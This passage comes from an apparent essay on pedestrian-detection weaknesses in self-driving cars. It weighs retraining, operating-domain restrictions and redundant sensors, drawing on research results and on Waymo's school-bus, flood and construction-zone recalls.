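Wrong labels can cause a weakness and also distort the test that measures it. If annotators overlook people in the dark, the detector learns to treat those shapes as background, and the test then counts correct detections as false alarms. Engineers can discover this only by relabelling a sample, which is slow. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators spent 1,500 person-hours matching errors to slices and correcting the boxes for a benchmark of weak slices built from about 12,000 images.

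If the labels are right and the model fails even on the images it trained on, it may lack capacity. If so, more data of the same kind will help little, and the model needs more parameters or sharper input images. Both take more computing time, which can delay braking.

The last possibility is that the sensor never captured the pedestrian. If a dark coat reflects so little light that its pixels have the same values as the wet road behind it, no amount of training will make it visible. Information theory states this as an inequality. Let $Y$ be whether a pedestrian is present, $X$ the image and $f$ any model that receives only the image:

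$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side is fixed once the camera has taken the image, so retraining can only bring the left-hand side closer to it. A model that also uses earlier images has more information available, but the same limit applies to the whole sequence.

A team can test whether the model has room to improve by recording the scene with a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, marking where people stood, and asking trained viewers to find them in the ordinary image. If the viewers succeed, the model can probably be improved. If they fail, a different sensor is probably a better choice than more training, although raw camera data can hold faint contrasts that people miss on a screen.

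Most weak slices probably have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues at Apple sort detection errors into semantic confusion, interference from an object's surroundings, and intrinsic visual difficulty. Better training can probably teach a detector to tell a dumpster from a truck, but it may do little to help it detect a person who is barely visible.

### Collecting data, retraining and retesting

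If data on the condition are missing, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for it, stage it on a test track or generate images of it. They need to set aside some real images for testing before training starts.

Simply adding the new images may not be enough. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a rare slice has little influence on the result. One alternative, known as GroupDRO, minimises the error of whichever group is worst:

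$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for its error on an example $x$ with label $y$, and $g$ for a group of examples, such as those from night rain or dry daylight. In practice, the method gives examples from the weak group more weight during training.

Engineers then test the new model on the weak slice and on every other slice where the old model was adequate. An unchanged overall average is not enough, because a large gain in night rain could offset a small loss on sunny days, which are much more common. Proving that a repair worked can also take more data than making the repair.

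### What retraining achieved in recent experiments

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the example. George, Khalid and colleagues used EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes from 31 European cities with far more labelled images from day than from night. They adapted an image generator to turn daytime photographs into night scenes and reused the daytime labels. They then fine-tuned two detectors trained on daytime images, Pedestron and YOLO26x, on different sets of night images and tested them on real night images. The scores are log-average miss rates, which average the share of missed pedestrians over several false-alarm rates.

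| Night images used for fine-tuning | Pedestron | YOLO26x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Synthetic only | 16% | 18% |
| Synthetic and a limited number of real ones | 14% | 17% |
| The full set of real ones | 14% | 16% |

Pedestron matched full real-night training once the researchers added real images equal to 20% of the synthetic set, which is encouraging for a manufacturer short of labelled night images. But the best result still leaves 14 of the original 20 percentage points. If the miss rate per encounter fell in the same proportion, retraining would reduce the slice risk by about 30%. That would be worthwhile, but not enough if the risk were ten times the permitted level. The remaining misses could come from the camera, the labels, the detector or a shortage of varied night scenes. The experiment also did not cover darkness combined with rain.

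George and colleagues tested the original detectors by day and by night to measure the gap in performance, but tested the fine-tuned detectors only at night. A manufacturer could not release a model on this evidence, because fine-tuning might have made it worse in daylight.

Zhang and colleagues show how much targeting can add to fine-tuning. Using their method, they found that Faster R-CNN, the older detector mentioned earlier, performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. They searched a large training set for similar images and gave these more weight during fine-tuning. The detector's score for bicycles, on a 0–100 scale that rewards correct boxes and few false alarms, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Fine-tuning on all bicycle images without extra weight for the slice raised it only to 28.6. These scores cover all bicycles, so improving the slice did not worsen detection of bicycles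 overall. They don't measure the detector's performance on cars or pedestrians.

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), a model trained only on real images could not detect the runway at night, while every model trained on synthetic night images could. However, the model trained purely on synthetic images did worse in daylight after the researchers added night scenes to its training set. An earlier comparison without night scenes found that mixing real and synthetic images improved the daytime score by 6.65% over real images alone, so synthetic data does not necessarily reduce daytime performance.

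### The Waymo school-bus recall

Laboratory tests can't show how a repair performs in traffic. Recall filings provide some evidence of this, although the best-documented recent case involves a car's whole driving response, not just its perception.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars have a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car moved off.

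Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. In December the company formally recalled the software in all 3,067 vehicles, which already had the correction. It linked the behaviour to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

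The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, told Waymo on 20 November that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses five more times since its letter of 5 November about the update. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later the regulator asked whether Waymo had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to stop driving during those hours. It considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

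In early December Waymo brought two cars to a district car park for four hours of tests with seven buses. The company described its work with the district as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*), which is the targeted collection that slice-discovery researchers recommend. Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January brought the district's total to 24 (FOX 7 Austin, 2026, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine violations since May 2025, also asked for a pause at pickup and drop-off times (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

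These reports suggest that the August release was not the only cause. If Atlanta's first violation dates from May, it came before that release. An Austin official also said that some cars had not stopped at all, whereas the filing describes cars that had stopped or were stopping before they drove on.

The violation of 12 January had another cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the logic for clearing the way could not have prevented the violation.

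Peña defended Waymo by saying that its cars safely pass through thousands of school-bus encounters a week and outperform human drivers. An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police compared repeat offences instead, and said that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a bus in the first semester had not received a second citation. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, but the same software drives every car and will repeat an error until someone corrects it. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

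On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that record reflects better driving, repeated repair eventually worked, but it took months longer than the first filing implied.

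### Delay, scarce data and new errors

The most serious objection to relying on repair is that cars keep driving with the weakness until it is fixed, which can take a long time. In another Waymo recall, cars had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers because of how the software detected or responded to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo had identified the weakness and was already working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The corrected software came out on 7 November and reached the whole fleet by 26 December, two years after the first listed collision.

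Waymo's reply to the regulator was about how its cars perform against other vehicles while the repair is under way. That argument has some force for the barrier collisions, which injured nobody, but it is much weaker for missed pedestrians, where a single failure can kill. The school-bus correction was quicker, but engineers were changing the priority between two rules. A camera model that needs a winter's worth of rainy-night data can't be corrected as quickly.

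Synthetic images are the main answer to scarce data, and the night-time results above partly support their use. However, a generator can distort or erase a distant pedestrian while leaving the label in place. George and colleagues address this with a second, fixed detector that penalises the generator when pedestrians become hard to find in the night version. This protects the labels, but it may also remove the pedestrians who are barely visible in the dark, whom a car most needs to detect. Testing still requires real night images.

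An update can introduce new errors, as in the school-bus case and, on a smaller scale, the runway detector's daytime loss. Developers can reduce this danger by changing less of the model. For YOLO26x, George and colleagues first kept most of the network fixed, then released it in stages at a lower learning rate. Developers can also keep the old model for daytime and use the new one only at night, which prevents new daytime errors as long as the car switches correctly. The repair then depends on recognising the condition, although darkness is one of the easiest to recognise. If a single model has to work in all conditions, a small loss in daylight can cancel a large gain in night rain, because the car spends so much more time in daylight.

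## The case for excluding the condition from operation

Excluding the condition reduces risk without waiting for a software fix. Waymo's cars kept hitting chains and gates for two years while engineers worked on the software. As soon as an operator keeps its cars out of night rain, their exposure to it falls, and the risk from that condition falls in proportion, whatever the miss rate is.

The operator also needs less evidence. Before releasing a retrained model, engineers have to show how often it misses pedestrians in night rain, which requires scarce test data. Before restricting the old model, they only have to show that it works well enough in the remaining conditions, and they should have that evidence from the original release. They don't need to know why the model fails in night rain either, because a restriction works equally well whether the training set had too few rainy nights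 or the camera never captured the pedestrian's dark coat.

An imperfect restriction can reduce risk more than a good repair. In the night-time experiment by George and colleagues, the best result was a 30% cut in the miss rate. Keeping cars off the road on only one rainy night in three would cut exposure by slightly more. This comparison overstates the benefit of restriction, though, because the nights it fails to exclude are probably those when the rain arrives suddenly and hard.

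### Writing the boundary

Shakeri builds an operating domain from statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false at a given time and place. Each statement compares one attribute with a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed below 60 km/h". A limit on rain has to be written as something like "rain rate below 5 mm per hour" rather than "no heavy rain", because two engineers could disagree about whether a shower is heavy.

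*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) lists operating limits for three motorway driving functions. The functions may operate only on German motorways, at up to 130 km/h, between −20 °C and +50 °C, in winds below force 8, and where the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.15. The list also rules out pedestrians and bicycles, but it sets no limit on rain or darkness. A camera that missed people on rainy nights would be operating within these limits, and only the restriction to motorways would protect anyone. Conrad and Schildbach were analysing the software that plans the car's path, so they had no reason to cover the camera. Engineers who find a condition in which perception is weak have to add the matching limit themselves.

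Exclusion is harder when the weakness lies in a combination of conditions. Suppose 20% of a fleet's driving is in darkness, 10% is in rain, and the two are independent. Night rain then makes up 2% of driving. If engineers require both "no darkness" and "no rain", they exclude 28% of driving, most of it dry nights and rainy days on which the model works well enough. They need a single statement that joins the two attributes, "daylight or dry".

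The boundary also has to be something that the operator can measure, and each kind has a typical way of failing.

| Boundary | Example | Check before the trip | Check during the trip | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | No driving after sunset | Compare the expected arrival time with sunset | Clock | A traffic jam delays the trip past sunset |
| Light level | Street brightness above a set value | Look up the route's street lighting | Light sensor | A street lamp is out |
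| Rain rate | Below 5 mm per hour | Forecast and weather radar | Rain sensor | A cloudburst starts within minutes |
| Road type | Motorways only | Plan the route on a map | Vehicle position | Someone walks away from a broken-down car |
| Map area | No streets that are known to flood | Plan the route on a map | Vehicle position | Water collects on another street |

Engineers can't set the limit at the point where the evidence runs out, because the car needs time to react. For rain, the threshold at which the car should begin to leave the road is roughly

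$$r_{\text{op}} = r_{\max} - e - g\,T$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the heaviest rain for which tests support the model, $e$ is the measurement error, $g$ is how fast rain can strengthen and $T$ is the time the car needs to reach a safe place. Suppose tests support the model up to 10 mm per hour, the sensor can be wrong by 1 mm per hour, rain strengthens by up to 0.5 mm per hour every minute, and the car needs eight minutes. The threshold is then 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 mm per hour. A car that could get out of traffic in two minutes could carry on until 8, so a quicker way of stopping safely also shrinks the part of the domain that engineers must give up.

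If a cloudburst strengthens by 2 mm per hour every minute, the formula gives a negative number, which means that no reading taken on the road would come early enough. The operator has to act on a forecast instead.

### Enforcing it before and during a trip

The check before a trip uses an uncertain weather forecast. If an operator cancels trips with a 10% chance of too much rain, nine in ten of them would have finished within the limits. If it runs them, one in ten will rely on the check during the trip. The accuracy of runtime monitors determines how well that check can work.

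*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) summarises Colwell and colleagues' "restricted operational domain", a scheme for checking limits during a trip. The limits can tighten while the car is driving. Monitors report the system's health, and a manager uses their reports to work out which restrictions currently apply. For example, if dirt covered part of the camera, the manager could lower the permitted rain rate for the rest of the trip. Another component checks whether the car is within the restrictions and passes the result to a supervisor, which selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

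Nolte and colleagues argue that, as well as being able to switch to an emergency mode, a car should have a planning system that knows the car's current limits, so that it can choose another road or slow down before the car reaches them. Such planning can take seconds, so they think the car may also need a separate fallback layer that reacts faster to critical errors.

### The flooded-road recall

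A Waymo recall in 2026 shows a restriction of this kind working on public roads, and where it failed. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

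The perception system had therefore worked. The weakness was in the response, because on faster roads the software could slow down for such water without stopping. Retraining the water detector would not have helped, but a restriction could help, since it keeps the car away from the water however the software would respond.

Waymo imposed a restriction the same day. It used weather-related controls on the service and changes to the cars' maps to narrow what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, almost the whole fleet, all of which already had the restriction. Waymo had needed eight weeks to install a correction across its fleet after the first known school-bus event.

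Waymo listed the restriction only as an interim remedy and wrote that it was still developing the final one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo appears not to have published one by late November, seven months after the flood.

In the meantime, the restriction had to work on its own. Nobody knows in advance exactly which roads will flood, so it excluded the times and places where flooding was likely. It therefore depended on how well weather information and maps predict flooding.

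On 20 May that prediction failed in Atlanta. A storm developed so quickly that an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, the company told CBS News (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). The same day, the journalist Rachael Knudsen was riding in another Waymo car that got out of one pool of water and drove into a second a few minutes later. She told the local station that the car had not slowed as much as she expected (WSB-TV, *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026).

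A boundary based on water depth would be more direct, but depth is hard to measure. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV that self-driving cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is. A car that can't tell 5 cm of water from 50 cm must either risk the deep puddle or stop at the shallow one. Stopping can block traffic, as a Waymo car did in early May at a wet stretch of road in Austin that drivers in the next lane were crossing without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

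Waymo had more warning before a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. The company watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet in advance, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Central San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, nearly as much as it gets in an average November. Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., but at least five cars had become stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another car that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers to go around it.

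Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service before the next storm's rain began, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, based on the forecast. It gave no date for the service's return. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Over seven months, the exclusion had grown from selected roads and times to whole cities, and then to a region under a forecast. Such growth is predictable when an operator enforces a limit through an indirect sign. Each time the sign misses a case, the operator has to widen the margin, which excludes more harmless trips.

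### Conditions that no boundary can exclude

A restriction works only if the car can recognise and avoid the condition. This is possible with flooding, darkness and freeways, but not with the conditions behind most weaknesses in perceiving people.

Children are a good test, because *Bias Behind the Wheel* also found that pedestrian detectors miss them more often than adults. An engineer can write "no children" into an ODD as easily as Conrad and Schildbach wrote "no pedestrians or bicycles". A fence and a traffic law help to keep children off a motorway, but nothing keeps them off a residential street, and the car could check for them there only by detecting them, which is the task the model is weak at.

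An operator can exclude the places and times where children are most common. For example, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving around school hours. Such a rule would reduce exposure, but children also walk to playgrounds at weekends, so it would leave much of the weakness in place.

If a model detects wheelchair users or people with dark skin less reliably, the operator cannot avoid the weakness by excluding particular streets or times, because these people can be on any street at any time. The operator has to improve the model, add a sensor or withdraw from the streets altogether. The same is true of people or objects that appear suddenly from behind parked vehicles.

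The operator can also choose a milder restriction and limit speed. At a braking rate of 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 6 metres from 30 km/h, not counting the distance covered before braking starts. Slowing down near schools does not change the miss rate, but it makes a late detection less dangerous.

### Who bears the restriction

Excluding a condition can mean excluding people. In medicine, this is called selective deployment. Suppose a program that detects skin cancer performs well on light skin and poorly on dark skin because its training data contained few images of dark skin. A hospital can use the program for everyone, wait until it works for everyone, or use it only for patients with light skin.

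Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu defended selective deployment in *The Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2024), using breast cancer and melanoma as their cases. They argue that using an AI program on everyone would harm the patients for whom it is inaccurate. Withholding it from everyone would lead to deaths among the patients it could help, without helping anyone else. They therefore accept temporarily excluding underrepresented patients when the program would harm them.

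The fairness objection is that the groups missing from the data are often those that medicine has already served badly, so the new program widens an existing gap in care. Vandersluis and Savulescu take this seriously, but answer that hospitals should address the injustice by other means, such as telling patients openly about the gap and offering extra services to those the program excludes. They say developers should also commit urgently to collecting the missing data, with regulation and public money where necessary.

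Their answer depends on those promises being kept. Once a product sells well to the majority, its developer has less commercial reason to pay for the missing data, and a temporary exclusion can last a long time. A fixed end date, or a rule that the program loses its approval if the data do not arrive, would make the argument much stronger. The quality of the alternative also matters. Excluded patients may lose little if they see a good dermatologist instead, but they lose a great deal if they wait months for an appointment.

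The argument carries over to driving only in part. When a hospital stops using a program on a patient, the program can no longer misdiagnose that patient. But selective deployment by type of pedestrian, or leaving some types out of the tests, would not reduce the risk to pedestrians whom a car detects poorly, because they would still cross the road in front of it.

Excluding night rain from operation looks fairer than driving in it. It protects pedestrians, who never agreed to the service and can't opt out of meeting it, and puts the burden on passengers, who can usually travel by other means. But a night-shift worker in a city without late buses loses more than a tourist does. An ODD that excludes poorly lit streets could also remove the service mainly from poorer districts without anyone intending it. An operator can check for this by comparing cancelled trips across districts, and could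 pay for replacement rides where cancellations cluster.

### Restrictions that exist only on paper

Critics of restrictions also suspect that an operator can use them to move failures out of the statistics. Suppose night rain makes up 2% of a fleet's kilometres and is ten times as dangerous per kilometre as other driving. If other driving has a risk of 1, the fleet's average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. If the cars stop driving in night rain, the average falls to 1. If the operator merely declares night rain outside the operational design domain (ODD) and the cars keep driving in it, the average stays at 1.18, but a report limited to driving inside the ODD would give 1.

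Real crashes support the criticism. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, under the control of the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla intended the system for roads without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A second driver died in a very similar crash in Florida in March 2019, again on a road with cross traffic. The documentation stated the limit before both crashes, but drivers still used the system on those roads.

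Waymo's flood restriction does much better on the same test because the company took cars off the road. An outsider could measure its effect by counting the hours cars spent on flooded streets before and after the change. The incidents in Atlanta and San Francisco would count as failures of the restriction, and an operator who dismissed them as events outside the ODD would deserve the criticism.

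Regulators can make relabelling harder. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim measure but recorded the flaw as a defect in every car and asked for a remedy. In California the ODD is also part of an operator's permission to drive. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025, which let it deploy in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. About a year later the same department barred its cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, so the company could not decide by itself to go back.

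### What restrictions cost in service

How much service a restriction removes depends on how often the condition occurs and how far the operator has to widen the margin. After the April flood, San Antonio went through Waymo's longest shutdown, and when the cars began driving there again in May, they still carried no passengers, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*. Passengers had by then been without the service for at least three weeks, although the hazard itself lasts only hours.

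After the Atlanta storm, Waymo paused service in six cities: Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It was then operating in ten major cities and providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. If trips were spread evenly, each city would account for about 7,000 a day, and pausing all six would cancel about 43,000 a day. The true number was probably lower, because the six did not include Phoenix, San Francisco or Los Angeles, where Waymo has operated longest. Service resumed in some of the six within days.

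Excluding a type of road disrupts less service on any one day but can last longer. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo also paused highway driving in May while it improved how its cars handle construction zones. In June Waymo decided on a recall, promising further operating procedures and software to keep the cars out of such zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars were back on freeways by autumn, but Waymo withdrew them from freeways throughout the United States after California's ban in November. It also recalled its software over closed freeway lanes before it had finished a remedy. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

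Cancelled trips can also have a cost in safety, because some passengers will travel in a car with a human driver. Let $R_s$ be the robotaxi's risk per kilometre in the weak condition, $R_h$ the risk of a human-driven car in the same condition, and $f$ the share of cancelled kilometres that people travel by human-driven car. Counting only harm from those two sources, a restriction prevents injuries overall if

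$$R_s > f\,R_h$$

Waymo's cars have 13 times fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to company data from 170 million driverless miles reported by the Los Angeles Times. If that ratio is right, every cancelled trip moves to a human driver, and human drivers are no worse in the weak condition than elsewhere, a restriction would reduce these crashes only if the robotaxi were more than 13 times as dangerous in that condition as on average. If half the cancelled trips don't happen at all, the threshold is 6.5. Human drivers also do worse at night in rain, which raises the threshold.

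This is the best argument against restricting a mild weakness, but the number behind it is an average over the conditions in which Waymo chose to drive. It includes little or no driving in the storms the company avoided, and a robotaxi that misses most pedestrians in some rare condition could be far more than 13 times worse there. Storms also keep people at home, so fewer of the cancelled trips would have moved to another car. Before the November pause, San Francisco's mayor was already asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel. An operator that wants to keep driving in a weak condition because human drivers are worse needs crash rates for its own cars and for human drivers in that condition.

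## The case for redundant sensors

A second sensor can let a car keep driving in conditions it would otherwise have to avoid. A domain restriction depends on forecasting or recognising those conditions in time, but a radar or thermal camera that runs all the time can detect a pedestrian even if the car hasn't recognised that the street is dark and wet. It can also help in situations that no restriction excludes, such as children on a residential street.

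The extra sensor has to work differently from the camera. Engineers often install two identical components so that one can take over if the other breaks, but a second camera of the same type would lose the dark coat against the wet road just as the first one did. In the notation used for retraining, where $Y$ is whether a pedestrian is present and $X$ is the image, adding the reading $Z$ of another sensor gives

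$$I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z \mid X)$$

The first term is the limit on what retraining can achieve. The second is the information about the pedestrian that the other sensor provides beyond what is in the image. It is never negative, but it is zero if that sensor only duplicates information in the image.

### Four sensors in bad conditions

An ordinary camera records reflected visible light. A thermal camera records the heat that people give off, at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, so it needs no lighting. Lidar sends out laser pulses, usually at about 1 micrometre, and times their echoes. Car radar sends out radio waves about 4 millimetres long and measures distance and speed directly.

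Wavelength explains much of how these sensors behave in bad weather. Droplets much smaller than a wave's wavelength barely disturb it. Fog droplets are typically 10 to 20 micrometres across, so they scatter visible light and lidar pulses but barely affect radar. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, which is much closer to radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar too.

| Condition | Camera | Thermal camera | Radar | Lidar |
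|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lamps | Works without light | Unaffected | Supplies its own light |
| Glare | Can wash out the image | Largely unaffected | Unaffected | Direct sun adds noise |
| Rain | Streaks, reflections, drops on the lens | Wet, cool clothing reduces contrast | Some loss in heavy rain | Shorter range, stray echoes |
| Fog | Distant objects fade | Helps in thin fog, less in dense fog | Little affected | Shorter range, echoes from droplets |
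| Snow | Flakes and a covered lens hide objects | Warm people stand out, unless snow covers the lens | Wet snow on the cover can block it | Flakes cause false echoes, ice can block it |

Experiments support parts of this comparison. The tests by Mahin and colleagues showed that the camera performs worse in fog, rain and darkness. In *LLVIP*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and thermal infrared images of the same dimly lit streets. The detector YOLOv5 scored 50.0 on the ordinary images and 61.9 on the infrared ones, on a 0–100 scale where more accurate boxes around people score higher. The cameras stood at fixed locations, so the gain could differ on a moving car.

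For *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) recorded lidar together with a newer type of radar that also measures height, in fog, rain and snow. Their radar detector held up better in sleet and heavy snow than a lidar detector, partly because sleet stuck to the front of the lidar. The detectors were tested on vehicles, though, and a person reflects far less radar energy than a car.

Older car radars also have coarse resolution, so a person beside a parked van can merge into the van's echo. This may be one reason adding radar has not solved night-time braking. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking, which typically uses cameras, radar or both, hit pedestrians about 27% less often than cars without it, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

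In *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*, published in Mobility Engineering Technology, two employees of the lidar company Velodyne argue that a manufacturer whose pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) fails in the dark should either sell it as "Daytime PAEB" or improve it, most likely with better sensors. Their evidence that lidar performs much better at night is a video of Velodyne's own test.

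Their method for calculating the range a sensor needs is more useful. They allow 0.25 seconds to process five sensor readings, 0.1 seconds for the brakes to respond and a two-metre gap after the car stops. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² therefore has to detect a pedestrian from about 23 metres at 50 km/h and 76 metres at 100 km/h. A lidar whose range shrinks to 50 metres in fog would still be adequate in town but not on a motorway.

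### When both sensors miss the same person

Suppose the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and the second sensor misses 2%, and the car brakes if either detects someone. The probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

If a camera misses 10% of people, a second sensor misses 2%, and the two fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of people. If the second sensor instead misses 20% of the people the camera misses, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, ten times as high.

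The higher figure is the worst case that these miss rates allow. In 1,000 encounters, the second sensor misses 20 people, and a joint rate of 2% means that all 20 are among the 100 whom the camera missed. The second sensor still catches the other 80, but the camera catches nobody whom the second sensor misses.

Engineers can express the dependence as the ratio of the actual joint rate to the rate under independence, which is 10 in this case. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sensors' misses is

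$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both}) - P_1 P_2}{\sqrt{P_1(1-P_1)\,P_2(1-P_2)}}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two miss rates. In the worst case this gives only 0.43. An engineer who considered that a moderate correlation and assumed independence would underestimate the risk tenfold.

The sensors' failures can be dependent even if neither sensor influences the other, for instance because heavy rain makes both worse at the same time. In the following example, the overall miss rates are still 10% and 2%, and the sensors fail independently within each type of weather.

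| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Second sensor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10% | 55% | 11% | 6.05% |
| Other | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 2% | 0.65% |

The overall joint miss rate is more than three times the 0.2% expected if the sensors missed independently. In heavy rain it is 30 times as high, and about 93% of all joint misses occur there. A second sensor that looks excellent on average may therefore help least in the conditions engineers added it to cover. Both sensors can also fail together because of a dirty windscreen, a common power supply, or training labels that contain the same mistakes.

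To measure the joint miss rate, engineers have to record both sensors in the slice and know from another source where people stood. If annotators mark pedestrians using only the lidar data, the count leaves out anyone the lidar missed. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 independent encounters without a joint miss. The night data used by Mahin and colleagues included fewer pedestrians than that, and the test would need pedestrians recorded at night in rain.

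### When the sensors disagree

The joint miss rate applies only if a detection by either sensor is enough to make the car brake, but under that rule the sensors' false alarms add up. Suppose the camera and the radar would each cause unjustified braking once in 6 million km. Each alone would meet the criterion in the ISO 21448 example, which allows at most one such event in 4 million km. A car that brakes on either signal would brake without cause about once in 3 million km and fail the criterion.

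If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false braking almost disappears, but the car misses everyone whom either sensor misses. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses 10% + 2% − 0.2% = 11.8% of people, which is worse than the camera alone.

Most systems therefore use sensor fusion, which combines the evidence before deciding. In a simple version, the software starts from the odds that a pedestrian is present and multiplies them by a factor for each sensor:

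$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{radar}} \times L_{\text{camera}}$$

Each $L$ is the probability of the sensor's output if a pedestrian is there, divided by its probability if no one is. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 20, the radar returns an echo that is 50 times as likely if someone is there, and the camera reports nothing. If the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and rarely reports people who don't exist, its $L$ is about 0.1. The odds are then 0.25, or a probability of 20%. If it misses 64%, as YOLO11m did at night, its $L$ is 0.64 and the probability is 62%.

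A car that brakes above 50% would stop for this pedestrian only if its software could estimate how unreliable the camera currently was. This weakens the main argument for redundant sensing, because the car again has to detect the condition. A neural network that receives data from both sensors can learn how much to rely on each, but if its training set has few rainy nights, it may learn to rely on the camera when it shouldn't. Engineers can reduce that risk by hiding one sensor's data at random during training. They can also have the car slow gently on one sensor's evidence and brake hard only once another confirms it. Some runtime monitors instead use the second sensor to check the camera's output.

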